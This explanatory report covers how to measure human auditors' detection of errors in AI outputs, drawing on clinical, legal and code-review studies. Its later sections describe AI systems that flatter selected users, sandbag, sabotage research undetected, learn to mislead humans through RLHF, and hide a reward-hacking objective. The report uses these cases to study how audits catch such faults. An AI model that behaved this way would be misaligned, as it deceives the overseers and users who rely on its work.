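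Reviewers' failure to correct flagged errors can change a decision. In his simulation of food-assistance payments, Chohlas-Wood lowered reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors from 80% to 60% and left flagging unchanged. The number of jurisdictions reaching the target fell from 19 to 17 with AI flags alone, and from 26 to 24 with ordinary checks added.

Scoring the second and third levels takes judgement because auditors describe faults in their own words. For example, someone has to decide whether "check her other medicines" counts as locating the blood thinner problem. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI models to classify whether each comment matched a planted error. The models' verdicts differed in 6.5% of cases, and about a third of all cases went to a further check with the full paper, mostly because the models' verdicts were uncertain. In a small test, two people scoring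 independently by a rule fixed in advance would serve the same purpose.

### How precise the result is

Suppose 20 auditors each read ten drafts, four of them with a planted error, and together they locate 24 of the 80 errors. The detection rate is 30%. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 80, this gives 30% ± 10 points, or about 20% to 40%.

That calculation treats the 80 results as independent, but four of them come from each auditor. A careful auditor may find all four errors while a hurried one finds none, so four results from one person contain less information about auditors in general than single results from four people. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

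1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of errors per auditor and ρ is the correlation between results from the same auditor. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 80 results are then worth about 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 16% to 44%. An organisation that had hoped to show a detection rate above 20% can no longer claim to have done so.

Adding auditors narrows the interval more than adding errors per auditor. If the rate stayed at 30%, doubling the errors to eight each would narrow the interval only to about 18% to 42%, while doubling the auditors to 40 would bring it back to roughly 20% to 40%. The correction is needed to predict how other, similar auditors would do. If the 20 auditors are the whole team and the aim is only to measure how well this team detects such errors, the narrower interval is about right.

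Results can also cluster by item. If all 20 auditors saw the same four errors, the 30% may mostly reflect how hard those four were. Giving different auditors different errors fixes this, whereas recruiting more auditors to check the same four wouldn't. Zubeldia and colleagues handled clustering by resampling, recalculating the result many times from randomly drawn sets of whole papers. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations. Their AI reviewers confirmed 10.5% of the possible errors in the full study, with an interval of 8.9% to 12.1%. Treating every possible error as independent would have made the result look twice as precise, with an interval of 9.7% to 11.3%.

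### How a test can mislead

Planted errors may be unlike real ones. If nearly everyone finds them, or if people with no knowledge of the subject do as well as experts, the errors are probably too obvious. Testers can also show the items, without the source records, to someone outside the test and ask which ones look edited. If that person does better than chance, auditors may be noticing signs of editing rather than the errors themselves. Results from even a realistic benchmark may not carry over to real work. None of the thresholds set for AI judges on the clinical benchmark transferred to real notes from commercial scribes.

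The mix of planted errors can be unrepresentative even if each error is realistic. Litvak spread errors evenly across the categories and warns that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Suppose auditors find 60% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 40%, but if four out of five real errors are omissions, the rate in practice is 28%. Reporting a separate detection rate for each type lets readers apply their own weights.

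When errors are more common in a test than in real work, a larger share of the auditors' flags will be correct, so flags look more trustworthy than they are. Testers can correct for that with arithmetic, but a change in the auditors' behaviour is harder to correct for. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more lines when the researchers told it that errors were more common, and people may do the same. Testers can check for this by running part of the test at a lower prevalence and seeing whether detection falls.

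Auditors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. An organisation can check for this by comparing records from the test with records from ordinary work, if it keeps both. If auditors spend four minutes on each test item and 90 seconds on each real one, the test doesn't measure their normal performance. The result is still useful as an estimate of what they can do at their best, which makes a poor score especially worrying.

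Too little time in a test makes capable auditors look poor. The signs are unfinished items, a detection rate that drops towards the end of the session, and much better results from auditors who worked faster or skipped less. If the job allows no more time than the test did, the low score is accurate, but the schedule is causing it.

A test that doesn't measure false alarms rewards auditors for flagging everything. Litvak acknowledges not measuring them. The two AI reviewers that caught the most planted errors made 512 and 704 comments on the ten papers, while the one that caught the fewest made 125, and nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the organisation whose checker has failed accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, its detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill (d′ is about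 0.86 in both cases).

### Planting errors in live work

A single test shows only how auditors perform on one day, and some professions test people repeatedly. As Gan and Gan describe, every licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor has to pass an operating test each year and practise specified abnormal events. But people still prepare for an annual simulator test. An organisation can slip planted errors into its auditors' normal queue to learn how they read on an ordinary day.

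In the clinic, a coordinator might add ten altered drafts to the 500 that nurses read each week. The nurses know that the clinic does this but not when. After a nurse decides on an altered draft, the system withdraws it whatever the verdict, records the result, and tells the nurse what the fault was. In 13 weeks the clinic would collect 130 results, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about nine percentage points. A sustained fall in that rate would suggest a change, perhaps in the workload, the staff or their trust in the system.

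The worst risk is that a planted error reaches a patient. The system that withdraws altered drafts must work even when a nurse approves one, and it must first be tested with harmless changes. A nurse who spots a dangerous dose can also cause trouble by telephoning the patient or a pharmacist before learning that the error was planted. Drafts addressed to invented patients reduce both risks, but nurses may learn to recognise them. If the coordinator alters a real draft instead, someone still needs to audit the original, because the nurse has read only the altered version.

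The clinic also has to exclude planted errors from its other figures. If they remain in the audit log, they will inflate the estimated fault rate, and any screening that learns from the log will learn to detect errors the coordinator made up.

The effect on the auditors is harder to predict. If only ten in 100,000 real drafts are faulty, nurses who read 500 random drafts a week will see a real fault about once every 20 weeks, and planted errors will outnumber real ones by 200 to 1. The planted errors may keep nurses alert, but then the measured detection rate is accurate only while the planting continues. Nurses may also learn that a strange draft is probably a test, and so may not escalate a real fault. Those who expect punishment for a miss have a reason to flag everything, or to warn each other when they recognise an altered draft. The clinic can lower these risks by using the results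 to improve training and workloads rather than to rank individuals, and by treating every flag as real until the coordinator confirms otherwise.

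## Which errors reviewers find in documents and code

In the published test closest to the clinic example, Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians check AI-drafted replies to patients. Other researchers have tested doctors on errors in clinical notes and developers on flaws in code. The share of errors found ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths, probably largely because the tasks were so different.

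### Errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. In a simulation, each physician read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered only general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

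| Error in the draft | Kind | Physicians who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medication name | Commission | About 7 of 20 |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Commission | About 7 of 20 |
| Failure to recognise signs of a blood clot | Omission | About 7 of 20 |
| Failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis | Omission | 5 of 20 |

The count for ketoacidosis comes from Medical Economics. The other three counts are inferred. PcMED Project reports that at least 13 physicians missed each error and that the average physician missed two thirds of the errors. Both can be true only if about 13 physicians missed each of the other three errors. The rates are imprecise because there were so few physicians, and the usual 95% interval for 7 out of 20 runs from 14% to 56%.

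The misspelling is the most surprising miss, because noticing it takes careful reading more than medical judgement. Some physicians may have skimmed past the name, and others may have seen the typo and decided that it didn't matter. The researchers scored whether the error was gone from the message the physician sent, so a physician who noticed an error and left it in counted as having missed it. These are therefore rates of repair, and the rates of noticing may be higher.

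Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 sent each draft with its error uncorrected, so at least four physicians per draft edited something else but left the error in. An organisation that treats every edited draft as proof of careful review will count these cases as successes.

Auditors' confidence in a system is a poor substitute for testing what they catch. After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental effort, 15 considered them safe to use and 14 considered them accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the errors. But only one physician had fixed all of the other four, so at least 14 of those who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient an error.

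Biro and colleagues suggest that trust contributed to the misses, because a run of sound drafts may have made the physicians less careful. That is plausible, but all 20 physicians worked with AI drafts, and no comparison group checked drafts written by a human colleague. The study therefore can't show whether the physicians missed errors because they trusted the AI or because busy people read any draft hastily.

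Clinicians in ordinary practice can also ignore a draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Low use means that fewer faulty drafts can reach patients. But the professionals may have rejected drafts because of their tone or length, or because no reply was needed, so low use doesn't show that they recognised the faulty ones.

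Real drafts also have a different mix of faults from the four in the simulation. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 real AI drafts from Stanford's health system alongside the patients' records and found errors in 57. Of those, 54 had a fault in clinical reasoning and 16 had a fault in communication or readability. The 57% is too high an estimate for all drafts, because the researchers chose half the sample from drafts that an AI checker had flagged. The mix of faults still suggests that missing the blood clot and ketoacidosis errors matters more for real work than missing the typo.

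### Errors in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher detection rates for two doctors who were explicitly looking for errors. The MEDEC dataset contains 3,848 clinical texts, a little over half of which have exactly one error. Each error is a wrong diagnosis, next step in managing the patient, treatment, drug or infectious organism.

The researchers created the errors in two ways. For most texts, they took a medical exam question and wrote one of its wrong answers into the patient's story. For the rest, medical students altered real hospital notes by replacing a medical term with a similar but incorrect one. Each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could always check it against the rest of the text.

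The doctors reviewed 569 of the texts without the answer key. They judged whether each text contained an error and, if so, identified the sentence and proposed a correction. The table gives the share of faulty texts that each doctor flagged and the share in which the doctor also located the error.

| Type of error | Doctor 1: flagged | Doctor 1: located | Doctor 2: flagged | Doctor 2: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
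| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Next step in management | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Drug | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Infectious organism | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The figures for organisms rest on very few texts, since the full test set has only 18 such errors. None of the other types is clearly easiest or hardest for both doctors. When each type is weighted by how common it is in the full test set, Doctor 1 flagged about 81% of the errors and Doctor 2 about 71%, but each located only about 66%. Much of Doctor 1's apparent advantage comes from texts where the doctor correctly flagged an error but pointed to the wrong sentence.

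In one example, two doctors reviewed a text and both missed its error. The text describes a 50-year-old woman with heartburn, a lump in her throat, pale skin and a low blood count, and says she has had a test for blood in her stool. According to the answer key, the right step was to refer her for an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. Doctor 1 objected instead that nobody had followed up an earlier cervical biopsy, and Doctor 2 passed the text as correct. A stool test is a plausible but poor choice for such a patient, and that kind of error is harder to notice than a statement that contradicts the facts.

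Ben Abacha and colleagues give each doctor's overall accuracy, 80% and 72%, but not a false-alarm rate. An approximate rate can be worked out, because accuracy combines faulty texts correctly flagged with sound texts correctly passed:

accuracy = P × H + (1 − P) × (1 − F)

Here P is the prevalence of errors, H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If 51% of the doctors' texts contained errors, as in the full test set, Doctor 1 wrongly flagged about 22% of the sound texts and Doctor 2 about 28%. o1-preview, an AI model from 2024, flagged about 95% of the errors, far more than either doctor, but its accuracy was only 67% because, by the same calculation, it wrongly flagged about 62% of the sound texts. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell faulty texts from sound ones, was about 1.4, between the doctors' 1.7 and 1.1.

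People without medical training can find errors that doctors would miss. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a 2020 American survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. The most commonly reported mistakes concerned current or past diagnoses. A patient can know whether she has ever had asthma without knowing which drug treats an infection. The survey recorded what patients believed to be mistakes, and there was no answer key to check them against.

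### Why the results can't be averaged

The physicians in Biro's study fixed about a third of the errors, and the doctors in MEDEC flagged about three quarters. These rates are so far apart that their average, a little over half, wouldn't describe either group or help predict how another group would perform.

The MEDEC doctors only had to look for errors, and about half of their texts contained one. Biro's physicians had replies to send, and 4 of their 18 drafts contained errors. The studies also measured success differently. A MEDEC doctor could succeed by flagging a text for the wrong reason, while Biro's physicians had to remove the error. The MEDEC doctors located two-thirds of the errors, but locating an error is still a more lenient standard than removing it.

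The material also differed, since two of Biro's four errors were omissions and MEDEC has none. Two doctors are too few to represent their profession, particularly when one flagged about ten percentage points more of the errors than the other. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The study whose task is closer to an organisation's own will give it a better first guess. A clinician who clears an inbox between appointments is much like Biro's physicians. An auditor who has no replies to write and has clear instructions to look for medical errors is closer to the MEDEC doctors, but will usually have far fewer errors to find. In either case, the organisation will learn more from its own test with planted errors than from the published figure.

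### Wrong content and missing content

Omissions deserve particular attention because they are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* brings together three published human audits of AI-written clinical notes, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Even if auditors caught omissions and wrong statements equally well, most of the errors they missed in such notes would be omissions.

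A lawyer can look up an invented citation in an AI-drafted brief but has to redo the research to find a missing ruling. *From Process to Evidence* therefore concludes that reviewing a draft can't satisfy a duty to catch omissions, even in principle. That goes a little too far, because a specialist who already knows the missing ruling will notice its absence without new research. The argument does hold for anything the reviewer doesn't already know, and a lawyer who uses AI for research is likely to be in that position. The problem also arises in practice, and the paper cites a New York judge who called AI-drafted filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions a major problem.

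Sampling doesn't reveal which arguments a brief has left out. In a document search, lawyers can run an elusion test, which samples the rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed, but a brief has no set of rejected arguments to sample. *From Process to Evidence* makes a similar contrast between the closed collection of documents in a lawsuit and a newly written text.

In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that judges may apply to AI-assisted filings. The rule requires filers to review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The duty of careful review may also cover missing authorities, but the rule specifies only fabrications, which are easier to check for than omissions because a filer can check one citation at a time.

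Some wrong statements are harder to check than others. A lawyer can catch a misquotation by opening the case and comparing the words, but catching a misstatement of what the court decided requires reading and understanding the decision. Lawyers often skip even the simplest check, which is to search for the cited case. *From Process to Evidence* cites a database of more than 2,200 court incidents involving AI hallucinations that a search could have prevented. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, so the number of incidents can't be turned into a detection rate.

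A wrong statement can also look ordinary to someone who lacks one piece of context. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two of three commercial AI scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. Someone reading only the note would see a normal examination, but the doctor who made the call, or an auditor who saw "telephone" in the appointment record, would know that no examination took place.

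Confirming an omission takes more reading than confirming a wrong statement, such as an incorrect dose, which a single sentence can show. To confirm that a clinical note never mentions an allergy, a reviewer has to read the whole note. In the same research, a physician on the team judged whether ten claimed omissions were genuine. Eight of the ten items showed only part of the note. The physician declined to decide on two of those, and commented on one that they would need to see more of the note to judge it.

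Perhaps surprisingly, Biro's physicians missed omissions and wrong statements at about the same rate. One likely reason is that they had the patient's message in front of them, which made omissions relatively easy to notice. A doctor who reads about a child's symptoms may think of diabetes before reading the draft, and can then notice that the draft doesn't mention it. One of the wrong statements, the outdated vaccination advice, was relatively hard to notice because nothing beside it showed that it was out of date.

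The similarity is also uncertain because the study contained only two errors of each kind. Physicians repaired wrong statements in about 14 of 40 cases and omissions in about 12 of 40. Allowing for chance, their true repair rate could be 25 percentage points higher for wrong statements or 15 points higher for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* suggests from this result that people don't share the difficulty with omissions that it found in AI reviewers, but rightly calls the comparison only indicative.

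The best defence against omissions is probably to decide what an output should contain before reading it. For example, a nurse reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient could first read the patient's question and medicines list, write down "blood thinner: warn about ibuprofen", and then check the draft for that warning. This takes longer and works only for needs the nurse can foresee, so it makes most sense for outputs where a missing warning could do serious harm.

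### Security flaws in code

Code reviewers face a similar problem, because a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker can exploit) is often a missing precaution in code that otherwise works. For example, a web page may display visitors' comments correctly but lack the step that stops a comment from running as a program in other visitors' browsers, an attack called cross-site scripting.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) put known vulnerabilities into Anchor CMS, a web application, and asked developers to find them. A later research paper, republished by HackerNoon, discusses this experiment together with studies of comments from real code reviews. It summarizes this research as showing that developers can spot certain vulnerabilities, such as cross-site scripting, but that code review is a relatively ineffective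 way to find security problems.

Records of real reviews can show which errors reviewers find, but not what share of all errors they find. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. The low number could mean that vulnerabilities were rare, that reviewers missed most of them, or both. There is no way to tell without a full list of the vulnerabilities in the code, and an organisation that looks back through its own audit logs has the same problem.

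Reviewers may miss security flaws partly because they are thinking about other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review. Most developers didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on. People can care about security without mentioning it first, so this doesn't show that they ignore it. But a reviewer who is checking whether a change works and is easy to read may never consider how somebody could abuse it.

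Warning reviewers about a vulnerability can help them find it. In an online experiment, 146 people, more than four fifths of them software developers, reviewed code that didn't properly check the input it received. The researchers then told them about the vulnerability and had them review the code again. Many who had missed it the first time found it. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice, since nobody did the second review without the warning.

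The warning worked much less well when the flaw didn't suggest a familiar attack. For example, many developers know to worry about a form that passes a visitor's text straight to a database, because attackers can use it to send commands. A shop that accepts an order for minus three items has also failed to check its input, but that mistake doesn't resemble a well-known attack. Participants in the experiment detected flaws far more easily when an attack scenario was visible, and many couldn't find the flaw without one, even after the warning. Someone hiding a deliberate flaw would therefore have good reason to avoid familiar patterns.

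Participants who reviewed code more often, and who thought more about security while writing it, seemed more likely to find the flaw. This doesn't prove that practice improves detection, because colleagues may ask developers who are already good at finding flaws to do more reviews. Still, when an organisation chooses security auditors, recent experience of reviewing code and an interest in attacks are probably better signs of ability than years in the profession alone.

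An organisation can apply the result about warnings at little expense by asking auditors whether every input is checked and what an attacker could send, rather than whether the code is "good". Similarly, a nurse told to look for drug interactions in a draft document will probably find more of them than one told to approve or reject it. But a narrow question may distract auditors from other faults, so they should also have some time to read without one.

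### How maintainers judge AI-written patches

Experts can also object to sound work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides unusually good evidence of this, because experts judged human work that their own projects had already accepted. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, recruited four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes enter a software project.

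The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI had written to fix real problems. These patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025. For the main analysis, METR used AI patches that had already passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years or months before. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches AI had written. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

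The reviewers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. If every merged patch was sound, the roughly 32% they rejected were false alarms. Because the sample was 47 patches, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%.

"False alarm" is too harsh a description of the maintainers' objections to the human patches. A project's standards can rise after it merges a patch, and the original reviewers may have missed a fault. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. Most of their objections seem to have been small. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there.

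Safety audits have a strong reason to separate serious faults from matters of taste. METR asked maintainers whether a rejected patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or fell short on quality, such as by being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. An organisation that stops an output for any of these reasons will have a much higher false-alarm rate than one that stops it only when the code doesn't work or does damage. If it records the reason for each flag, it can calculate both rates.

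METR used the human patches to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers accept 68% of sound human patches and 34% of a model's patches, the model's score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests still wouldn't have been merged. Maintainers rejected some because they didn't solve the original problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

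The correction depends on an assumption that matters for audits. If s is the true share of sound patches, then the share that reviewers accept is

A = s(1 − F) + (1 − s)(1 − D)

where F is the false-alarm rate and D is the detection rate. METR's division gives the right value of s only if D is 1, meaning that the maintainers never accept a faulty patch. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the faulty ones. With A at 34% and F at 32%, the true share of sound patches is then (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.32), or about 29%. METR wanted to compare the maintainers' standard with the automated tests, and its method is reasonable for that. An organisation that wants to know how many outputs are really sound needs a detection rate too.

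METR's study can't show how often maintainers judged the AI patches correctly, because there was no independent record of which patches were faulty. A maintainer who rejected one may have been right or wrong, and any faults in the accepted patches remain unknown. The blinding was also imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers could have recognised human patches already in the project or guessed from the style that AI had written others.

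The results also varied between projects. On METR's corrected scale, the gap between the share of AI patches that passed automated tests and the share maintainers accepted was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so a large gap could reflect the project, its AI patches or one strict maintainer. Even the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches. An organisation can avoid this uncertainty by having two auditors review some of the same items and measuring how often they agree.

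### Comparing the error types

The table brings together the evidence on documents and code. The ratings are for the strength of the evidence on how often people find each type of error. That evidence can be weak even when it is clear why an error is hard to find.

| Error type | What makes it easier to find | What makes it harder to find | Evidence on human detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name or term | The mistake is visible in the text | Readers skim, or decide it doesn't matter | Weak: one error and 20 physicians in Biro's study |
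| Outdated advice | The auditor knows the current guidance | The text reads as if it were correct | Weak: one error and 20 physicians in Biro's study |
| Wrong diagnosis, treatment or drug | Other parts of the text contradict it | The wrong choice is plausible | Moderate for experts looking for errors: hundreds of texts but only two doctors |
| Invented legal citation | A database search settles it | Nobody runs the search | Weak: many known failures, but no detection rate |
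| Missing warning or urgent diagnosis | The auditor reads the patient's message and forms a view first | The draft is fluent and answers a milder problem | Weak: two errors and 20 physicians in Biro's study |
| Missing legal authority | The auditor already knows the ruling | Finding it means redoing the research | Very weak: a sound argument without a measured rate |
| Vulnerability with a familiar attack | The auditor expects security flaws and recognises the pattern | The auditor is checking only whether the code works | Moderate: an experiment with 146 participants, with support from studies of real reviews |
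| Vulnerability without a familiar attack | The auditor thinks through unusual inputs | A general warning is often not enough | Moderate that it is harder, from the same experiment |
| Code that passes tests but is unfit to merge | The auditor knows the project well | Serious faults and matters of taste get mixed together | Moderate that experts object to such code, but no detection rate |

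## Faults that reading the output cannot show

An attentive reader could have found most of the errors in those studies. The physicians in Biro's study had the misspelled medication name in front of them, and most sent it anyway. More time, clearer instructions or a second reader might have helped. Other faults leave no sign in the output, so even a skilled reader will miss them if she reads only the output.

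Whether an auditor can find a fault by reading the output depends on what she knows and which documents she has. A reply about ibuprofen can look fine to a nurse who sees only the draft, but dangerous to one who also has the patient's medicines list. A specialist can notice that a legal brief omits a ruling if she already knows the ruling. If an expert with unlimited time and every document the auditor normally gets would find the fault, the organisation can improve its auditors or their working conditions. Otherwise, it needs another kind of evidence.

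### Harm spread across many acceptable outputs

Suppose the clinic's system drafts replies to patients with back pain. It offers some an appointment and suggests exercises to others, and either can be reasonable. But it offers appointments to 30% of the patients who write in fluent English and to only 24% of patients with similar symptoms who don't. A nurse who reads fifty of these replies one by one sees sound advice in each.

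The clinic can detect the harm by counting what the replies offered to each group of patients, without deciding whether any single reply is faulty. It would need more than 850 replies to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with the usual 5% significance test. But somebody has to think of comparing patients by language, and the same replies could contain a gap by age or sex that nobody looked for.

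*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a model built for testing that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who read its kind comment on one researcher's draft wouldn't see a fault.

### Work done below the system's ability

The clinic also asks its system to plan the week's home visits. The plan reaches every patient on time with 14 hours of driving, but the system could have found one that took 11. The longer plan contains no errors, so an auditor would pass it. She could discover the loss only by comparing the plan with something else, such as another system's plan or the same system's results in similar weeks. The loss here is small, but a system that searches software for security flaws could do serious harm by searching less well than it can.

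A comparison can show that better work was possible, but not why the system fell short. The request may have been unclear, the attempt may have been unlucky, or the system may have held back. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, expect that when poor work looks like honest mistakes, auditors may have to examine average performance over many tasks instead of individual records. They add that Anthropic's automated auditing agents don't yet do this effectively.

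### Results that can be checked only by repeating the work

An AI agent might test a new wording for a clinic's appointment reminders and report that missed appointments fell by 12%. Even if the report is clear and its table adds up, a reader can't tell from it whether the agent left out some patients or counted cancelled appointments as kept. To check, somebody has to recount from the appointment records.

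*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, argues that the final paper alone may not reveal many problems of method. It recommends that developers publish their systems and keep thorough logs. Logs can settle some questions without repeating all the work. If an agent tried 20 wordings that made no difference, and each had a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one looked successful. The report might describe only that one, while a complete log would list all 20. A log helps less if the agent miscounted in a step that looks routine.

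Medicine has the same problem with human researchers. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, a paper on identifying untrustworthy clinical trials, warns that established checks of a trial's quality would not identify false data. Several reviews concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, but the reviewers had unknowingly included trials that appear to have been partly or wholly invented. A spreadsheet said to hold one trial's data contained repeating blocks. Without those trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit.

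How much checking the underlying data adds is harder to say. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, Carlisle found false data in 14% of more than 500 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* gives Carlisle's figure as 44%, based on a review of individual participants' data. The higher figure probably covers only the trials for which such data were available. If so, the difference is weak evidence that checking the data finds problems that reading the report misses, because a journal may be more likely to request the data when it already has doubts about a trial.

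### Aims that have not yet affected any output

An AI system can have a tendency that no request has yet triggered, and reading its past outputs won't reveal it. For example, a clinic's AI system might steer people towards one insurer whenever they ask about insurance, but the patients may so far have asked only about their health. Similarly, a purchasing manager who plans to give next year's cleaning contract to his cousin may do faultless work until the contract comes up, so reading this year's orders won't reveal the plan.

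The number of faulty outputs, k, is then zero, so the chance of catching at least one, 1 − (1 − fd)^k, is also zero, even if auditors read everything and never miss a fault. The clinic could send the system invented questions about insurance, but it would first have to suspect that insurance mattered.

### Why honest mistakes are a poor guide to deliberate flaws

The overall result of a planted-error test depends on the mix of errors the testers chose. For honest mistakes, an organisation can estimate the real mix from past incidents and adjust the result to match. It can't do this for deliberate flaws, because whoever or whatever produces them may favour the types that auditors are least likely to notice.

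Suppose testers plant equal numbers of four types of error, and auditors find 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of them respectively. The overall detection rate is 50%. If every deliberate flaw in the real outputs were of the hardest type, the auditors would find only 20% of them. If the flaws were of a fifth type that nobody had planted, the test would provide neither an estimate of the detection rate nor a lower limit on it. Planting a hundred times as many errors of the original four types would make the confidence interval around the 50% ten times narrower, but it would tell the organisation nothing more about the fifth type.

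Deliberate flaws may not always be harder to find than honest mistakes, since a clumsy one may be more obvious. But *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) reports that human auditors with 90 minutes per case did not tell deliberately corrupted research from honest research significantly better than chance.

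Detection rates for unintended errors can also go out of date. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to notice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) disputes the strength of that evidence, citing major bugs and a failed replication in the one setting it retested. However, it didn't repeat the human part of the study, and it accepts that the risk is plausible. An organisation has good reason to repeat its planted-error test when the model changes, using errors typical of the new model.

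### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

Examining the model itself can reveal things that its outputs don't. In the exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes. Reward models are systems that imitate human judgement during training. The trained model knew of 52 such mistakes, all invented for the exercise. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong, such as in sushi. The researchers also trained it not to admit why it did this.

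An auditor checking recipes would remove the chocolate that didn't belong and move on. The four teams in the exercise had a harder task. After a period of open investigation, they received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* explains that the successful teams found the small set of training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

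The best-performing team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with sparse autoencoders, a technique for identifying the concepts active inside a model. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning located the documents just as well. But a search that started from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returned only more recipes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to link the same recipe to the reward models' mistakes, and by switching the relevant concepts on and off, they confirmed that these concepts caused the chocolate to appear. Anthropic still doesn't claim to have shown that such techniques are valuable in real audits.

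Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. If exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also warns that in real cases there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong. Because the exercise didn't include a model without a fault, it can't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

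### Later tests of examining models

AuditBench tested the approach on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, but used an AI investigator instead of people. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average across tools was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest. Better access didn't always improve the audit, because the investigator ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools.

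In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models using seven different methods, and tried to keep each habit about equally strong. How easily tools for examining models could reveal the habit still depended heavily on the training method, and methods closer to ordinary development often made it harder to find. Similarly, planted errors in documents may be easier to spot than real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also considers it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with naturally occurring ones.

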